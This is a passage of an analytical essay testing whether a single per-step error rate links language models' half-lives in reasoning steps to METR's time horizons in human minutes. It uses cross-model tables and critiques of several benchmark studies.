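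## Converting steps into human working time and testing the same models on both

If one error rate governs both curves, a half-life in steps should convert to METR's horizon in minutes at a fixed amount of human time per step, τ:

T50 = τ × half-life in steps

For one model and one experiment, some value of τ will always make the equation true. The single-rate claim is testable because the same τ should also work for other experiments and models.

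### What one step would be worth

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a T50 of 59 minutes. The step accuracies that Chapra and colleagues fitted to its answers also give three half-lives in steps.

| Task | Step accuracy | Half-life | Human time per step (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers | 0.987 | 53 steps | 1.1 minutes |
| Grid | 0.929 | 9.4 steps | 6.3 minutes |
| Relations | 0.863 | 4.7 steps | 12.5 minutes |

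The values of τ differ by a factor of eleven. METR's other estimates of this model's horizon are between 55 and 60 minutes, so using one of those instead would hardly change the values of τ.

The spread alone doesn't refute a single rate, because the steps differ in size. The three values would be consistent with each other if people took eleven times as long over a new alliance as over a pointer update. But the values would also have to match the time people actually take, and 1.1 minutes is a long time for an update that may change a single digit. If an update takes a person ten seconds, Claude's half-life on the pointers is about nine minutes of human work, a seventh of its horizon on METR's tasks.

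For GPT-5, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. It added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, and its T50 is 137 minutes. Dividing the T50 by the number of steps gives just under four seconds per step. That is an upper limit, because the half-life must be longer than the length at which GPT-5 still succeeds 80% of the time. If the error rate is constant, the half-life is about 6,800 steps, or 1.2 seconds per step. Hardly anyone can find a word in a list of 100 and add its number to a total that fast. At ten seconds per word, GPT-5's half-life would be about 19 hours of human work, eight times its METR horizon.

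Part of the mismatch arises because METR's agents can run code. They could write a short program to make all 53 pointer updates without an error, whereas Claude had to make them in text. The steps that agents fail in METR's suite are presumably ones they can't do with a short program.

### Models with both measurements

If τ depends only on the task, every model should give the same τ on that task, so a model with twice another's half-life in steps should also have twice its T50. Nine models in the experiments described so far have both a METR horizon and a usable number of steps. The horizons in this table come from METR's original task suite.

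| Task | Model | Steps at 50% success | T50 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | GPT-5 | 6,800 | 137 min | 1.2 s |
| Running sum | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,340 | 75 min | 3.4 s |
| Running sum | Grok 4 | 1,190 | 109 min | 5.5 s |
| Running sum | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 40 min | 6.4 s |
| Permutation puzzles | GPT-4o | 22 | 9 min | 25 s |
| Chain of tool calls | Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 5 min | 27 s |
| Chain of tool calls | DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 18 min | 1.7 min |
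| Pointers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 59 min | 1.1 min |
| Pointers | DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 18 min | 1.2 min |
| Grid | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.4 | 59 min | 6.3 min |
| Grid | DeepSeek-V3 | 8.8 | 18 min | 2.1 min |
| Relations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.7 | 59 min | 12.5 min |
| Relations | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8 | 18 min | 9.9 min |
| Deduction with required steps | gpt-oss-120b | 4.6 | 45 min | 9.8 min |

Not all the step counts were measured directly. Sinha and colleagues measured the running sums at 80% success, and the table converts them to 50% by assuming a constant error rate per step, which is the assumption in question. GPT-4o's figure comes from the formula of Guo and colleagues, in which the error rate rises with depth. The figure for the chain of tool calls is interpolated between Mittal's results at eight and 16 steps. The DeepSeek rows also assume that all the researchers tested the same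 version of V3.

τ varies about 600-fold across the table, which rules out a universal conversion between steps and minutes. This is to be expected, since a step can be anything from an addition to an update to a web of alliances. Comparing models on the same task is a fairer test of the single-rate model.

GPT-5's half-life on the running sum is 18 times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its METR horizon is only 3.4 times as long. Both measurements are rough, since METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 68 to 281 minutes and the step counts rest on a few dozen runs per model. That could explain a twofold mismatch between the ratios, but probably not this fivefold one. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also swap places between the two rankings, which could easily be noise because METR's intervals for their horizons overlap widely (48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 38 to 132 for Claude).

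The comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DeepSeek-V3 is more favourable. Claude's METR horizon is 3.3 times as long, and its half-life is 3.5 times as long on the pointers and 2.6 times as long on the relations. On the grid, however, their half-lives are almost equal. The two close matches are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the relational task produced few successes and a constant error rate fitted DeepSeek's pointer results badly. The measures disagree again for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, whose METR horizons differ by a factor of 3.6 although both models fall to 50% success at about 11 tool calls.

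A rougher comparison comes from *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), in which models predict the state of a game after a series of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS at every number of moves. The order is reversed in METR's horizons, which are 40 minutes for Gemini and 45 minutes for the larger GPT-OSS model.

Ratios of METR horizons also change with the task suite. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, T50 rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times the older model's to 59 times, and no single ratio of half-lives in steps could match both figures.

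We can't use the strongest data on deduction depth in this comparison. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on long Prolog proofs, but METR's results page lists both among the recent models without a time horizon.

### How many steps fit into a minute

Another way to estimate τ is to count the actions in agents' logs for tasks whose human working time is known. The count depends on what qualifies as an action. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task.

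The human working time per step varies enormously, even when each step is a tool call. *ClawBench* (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday online tasks that took people a median of 266 seconds. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) estimated the number of calls in a correct solution for longer office and programming tasks.

| Type of work | Human time | Tool calls | Human time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
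| Everyday web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4 minutes | 61 | 4 seconds |
| Everyday web tasks, Qwen 3.5 | 4.4 minutes | 37 | 7 seconds |
| Software engineering | 45–60 minutes | 15–25 | 2–4 minutes |
| Document processing | 45–60 minutes | 4–8 | 6–15 minutes |

The web figures count every call in a run, including wasted ones, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. But an hour of software work still contains about three times as many calls as an hour of document work within *Beyond pass@1*, which uses the same method for both. An agent can read a long report in one call, whereas a person has to read it page by page.

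A constant number of steps per minute of human work wouldn't be enough on its own, because the steps must also be equally likely to fail. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, as a constant rate requires. But 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were hard for agents, compared with 76% of those that take more than two hours. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the difficulty of the short tasks to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen.

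### Does success fall faster than geometrically?

Khanal and colleagues ran the largest study of this question. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model had three attempts at each task in each of two scaffolds, and the researchers analysed 23,392 completed runs. Each field has 33 tasks in each of four bands of human working time. The times are estimates, which the researchers checked against their own on a sample of tasks.

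| Human time | Average of ten models | Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 75.8% | 92.9% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 47.5% | 92.9% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 22.2% | 84.8% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 34.3% | 79.8% |

The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than geometrically and attributes this to errors causing more errors. Its main example is Qwen3 30B. Khanal and colleagues treat a task in the 30–120 minute band as four times as long as one in the shortest band, so a constant error rate predicts a score of 0.758⁴, or 33%. The model scored 22.2%.

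But by the study's own bands, tasks in the third band take humans at least six times as long as tasks in the first, not four times, because the shortest task in the third takes 30 minutes and the longest in the first takes five.

| Assumed ratio of lengths | Predicted success | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 22.2% |
| 5.4 | 22% | 22.2% |
| 6 | 19% | 22.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 22.2% |

Any ratio above 5.4 reverses the conclusion. At a ratio of six, the difference is well within the margin of error. At 15, which is plausible for typical tasks in the two bands, Qwen's success rate falls far more slowly than a geometric decline would predict. The paper's other example has the same problem. It treats tasks of 5 to 30 minutes as twice as long as the shortest ones and finds that Mistral Nemo did worse than predicted, but with a ratio above 3.4, the same results would be better than predicted.

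A factor of four could still be right for the number of tool calls. Khanal and colleagues estimated that number for every task, so they could have used it in the prediction. The same results show errors building up faster or more slowly than a constant rate predicts, depending on how human working time is converted into steps, and the example doesn't justify its conversion.

The longest tasks show more clearly that success falls less than a constant error rate per minute predicts. They take people at least 24 times as long as those in the first band, so a constant rate would cut DeepSeek V3's success from 92.9% to 17% or less, but it was 79.8%. Qwen3 30B did better on tasks of over two hours than on those of 30 to 120 minutes, which a constant rate can't explain.

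Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before the agent completed a subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, which the researchers take as a sign of correlated errors. However, every task has three to six subtasks, whatever its length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task is much bigger than that of a five-minute one. If it were 24 times as long, a constant error rate would raise the share of such runs from 1% to 21%.

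DeepSeek V3's results raise a more basic difficulty. METR gives the model a T50 of 18 minutes, and a constant hazard with that half-life predicts about 1% success at two hours. METR's shallower logistic curve would also predict far less than 80%. The mix of fields can't explain the gap, because the model also succeeded in 75% of its runs on software tasks of 30 minutes or more. A later version of V3 or generous estimates of human time may explain some of it. But both studies already measure length in human minutes, so no steps need converting, and an error rate per minute from one set of tasks still doesn't carry over to the other.

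### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested how far its horizons carry over to other domains by applying the same kind of logistic curve to nine existing benchmarks. For the best models of 2025, horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer and web use, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

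With one error rate per step, that gap would have to come entirely from the number of steps per minute of human working time. Each tool call corresponded to 4 to 7 seconds of human time on web tasks and 2 to 4 minutes on software tasks, so equal error rates per call would make web horizons roughly 15 to 55 times shorter than software horizons. These figures come from different tasks and later models, but they suggest that more steps per minute could account for much of the gap.

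A higher error rate per step probably accounts for some of it too. The post says OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, an error that an agent typing commands can't make. OSWorld's horizon is also especially uncertain, because METR had only overall scores and assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as in its own suite.

The slopes METR could fit differed between fields, whereas a constant hazard would give the same slope in every field. Success fell much more steeply with human time on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, than in METR's own suite. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's harder problems are not just longer versions of its easy ones.

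Results on video questions support counting steps rather than minutes. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A constant error rate per minute of video would have reduced it to guessing on the longer videos. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps, since the questions stay about the same length. When METR ran GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video, the length of those parts made no clear difference to the model's performance.

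### A separate rate for each field

A defender of the single-rate model can drop the assumption that steps convert to minutes at the same rate in every field. Each field would then have its own error rate per minute, set by how many steps a minute contains and how risky they are, and progress in AI would lower all the rates together. This would explain why horizons differ so much between fields while their trends look alike. METR found that horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software and were roughly two years behind. Closing a 50-fold gap in two years takes 5.6 doublings, or about one every four months, which is consistent with the measured trend.

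It also predicts that the ratio between two fields' horizons should stay the same as models improve. METR's results contradict this at the extremes. The horizon for mathematics contests doubled about every three months, and the one for Tesla's self-driving software about every 20 months. At those rates, the first grows by a factor of 16 in a year and the second by a factor of 1.5, so the ratio between them changes by a factor of about ten. Driving may be a special case, since it relies on different AI systems and METR measured it by another method. Even among the software and reasoning benchmarks, doubling times ranged from two to six months, though METR warns that individual results are noisy.

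*Beyond pass@1* allows a test with the date held out of it. If every model's errors scaled by the same factor in all fields, every model would find the same fields hard. These are the success rates on tasks of 30 minutes or more:

| Model | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 77% | 50% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 68% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 79% | 84% |

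Llama 3.3 70B is far worse at software than at web research, and the reverse is true of GLM-4.5 Air. One error rate for each model can't reproduce both models' results, whatever rates are used to convert steps into human working time in the three fields, so each model needs a separate error rate for each field.

The defender can narrow the claim again, to one kind of task at a time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) does this when it suggests that METR-style horizons can inform estimates of step accuracy once they are calibrated to the decisions a particular task requires. Meyerson and colleagues provide evidence that such rates exist, since they found that error rates per move stayed stable as their Towers of Hanoi puzzles grew. But the calibration has to come from the task itself. To predict an agent's horizon on software from its error rate in deduction, a researcher would first have to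 measure how often it fails at software, which would make the deduction result unnecessary.
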